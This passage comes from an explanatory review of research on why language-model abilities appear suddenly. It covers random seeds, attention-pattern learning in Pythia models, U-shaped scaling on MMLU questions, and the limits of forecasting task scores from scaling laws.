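The models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. One-layer models were perfect on the lengths seen in training but never handled the longer numbers, however wide the models were. Most runs just above the minimum size still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably conclude that the task needs a larger model than it does.

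To study larger models without training each from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open language model, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

| Model | Share of MMLU in the mixture | Results on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
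| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Above 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

Chance is 25% on this test, and runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. Across the runs that used 10% MMLU, the distribution of loss on MMLU answers also had more than one peak. The distribution of training loss had a single, smooth peak, so it didn't show the split between runs. This is a reason not to take the loss threshold of 2.2 too literally, since two runs with nearly the same loss can fall on opposite sides of a jump. However, the experiment mostly concerns the answer format, and resetting two layers of a trained model isn't the same as training it again.

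A third experiment shows that failure doesn't always mean a lack of capacity. Small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. New sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

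A task's compute threshold therefore varies from run to run, and some of the smoothness that looks like a spread of difficulty may come from chance. Imagine 100 equally difficult tasks, each of which a run learns or fails to learn independently of the others, with a probability that rises slowly with compute. The average score would rise smoothly even though the tasks don't differ in difficulty. If all 100 tasks instead depended on the same chance event, such as learning the answer format, the average would jump. A spread of difficulty is compatible with both outcomes but doesn't predict either one, and a forecaster can give at most a probability for a single run.

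### Learning which tokens to attend to

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect sudden gains to a transformer's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. For each task, they looked for the first saved copy of the model whose most likely next token was correct.

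One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Because that probability is a continuous metric, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump.

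The researchers compared the copies of the model saved just before and after the jump. They ran the same prompt through both and replaced the attention pattern of one head in the earlier copy with the pattern from the later one. They tested every head this way, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once. This recovered most of the gain, even though the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. In the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first string.

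The same method worked on three other tasks: repeating a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Numbered lists were also one of the clusters Michaud and colleagues had found when they looked for separate skills in Pythia, so this is direct evidence that at least one proposed skill appears suddenly.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a curve, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared early. It probably overstates the role of those 16 heads somewhat, since the researchers chose them for their effect on the same prompt. It also can't be used to forecast the ability, because the transplant requires a later copy that already has it.

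Baherwani and colleagues found that even on a simple copying task, performance jumped at different times for different prompts. In the largest models, the important attention heads overlapped between prompts about five times as much as expected by chance. Because the jumps are spread out, a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

These random times seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that sudden changes in token loss were surprisingly consistent across seeds. Both can be true if a token's learning time varies less across seeds than learning times vary across tokens. Comparing the two kinds of variation for the same tokens would show how much of the spread in learning times reflects difficulty and how much reflects luck.

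Artificial tasks helped show what makes an attention pattern hard to find. In one, each output bit depended on whether certain input bits contained an odd number of 1s, as in multitask sparse parity. With 8 input bits, a small transformer could learn any pattern. With 16, it struggled when each output depended on about half of them, and with 32 it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible patterns may be part of the reason, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8.

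In the other task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, so the pattern stayed simple. Longer rows still multiplied the length of the plateau before any progress. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps whatever the row length. Changing the number of rules had little effect on the plateau. The models were therefore slow to find the right cells but could easily use them once found.

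Context length and sparsity can be measured before training and change learning times by large factors, and models learn each pattern abruptly. If natural text needs patterns of widely varying difficulty, this spread of difficulty would explain both the sudden gains on single skills and the smooth average loss. On the artificial tasks, we can predict the order in which a model learns patterns, but not exactly when it learns each one in a given run. Nobody has measured how these difficulties are distributed in natural text, and the Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and did only elementary tasks.

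### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat while scores rise on one group of questions and fall on another. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option.

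As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. Before the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat. The jump began at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks.

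They suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that misleads slightly better models. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations assigned a probability of 18% to the correct answer and 29% to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". For easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which performance worsens for a while as networks get larger, then improves again.

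The way they sorted the questions may have created some of this pattern, because they defined a question's difficulty by how well models below the jump did on it. Suppose that models become more confident before they become more accurate, perhaps by favouring the first option. They will then do better on questions where that option is correct and worse on the rest, so the first group will count as easy and the second as hard. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The options were 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and small models gave them probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9% respectively. This looks more like a preference for the first option or the largest number than knowledge of opinion in 1935. Sorting the questions by an independent measure of difficulty would help show whether the original sorting created some of the pattern.

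If the opposite trends are real, they contradict the threshold model, in which more compute never makes a model worse at a task. The jump would then occur because the two trends stop cancelling each other out, and no distribution of thresholds can reproduce that.

Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the jump from the results of smaller models. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extended both, and averaged them. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering, this predicted the rise better than a standard S-curve. But they located the start of each jump by eye, using results from models on both sides of it, and chose each group's type of curve to match the shapes they had observed. Someone without the larger models wouldn't know where to stop collecting data or which curves to fit, so the method has not yet predicted a jump that nobody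 had already seen.

### Forecasting scores from small models

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often the loss predicts scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, the 39% mentioned at the start, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula linking the score to the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- **Inverse:** scores got worse as the loss improved.
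- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction.
- **Noisy:** scores improved, but very irregularly.
- **Trendless:** scores showed no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Only the last of these is emergence in the usual sense. A spread of task difficulty is compatible with breakthroughs, but inverse and nonmonotonic trends contradict it for the same reason that Wu and Lo's results do.

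The classification also depends on the experiment. A second study included ten of the same tasks. Results on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ looked trendless in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training collections seemed better. The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and tasks, and better methods may raise it.

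Average performance across tasks is easier to forecast than performance on individual tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the source of the 46 tasks, reports a scaling law that links loss to average performance but leaves the prediction of individual tasks to future work. A spread of task difficulty would produce this contrast, but so would averaging alone if the irregularities on different tasks were mostly unrelated.

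More recent work hasn't removed the problem. In their 2026 review, Lourie and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen metrics make some scores more regular, but not all. They add that task scores are hard to forecast partly because the underlying training runs are hard to tune, and that these difficulties compound over several stages of training and many tests. Random seeds may cause some of the remaining irregularity. On some of the noisy and nonmonotonic tasks, runs could be splitting into successes and failures, and training several models at each size would show which tasks these are.
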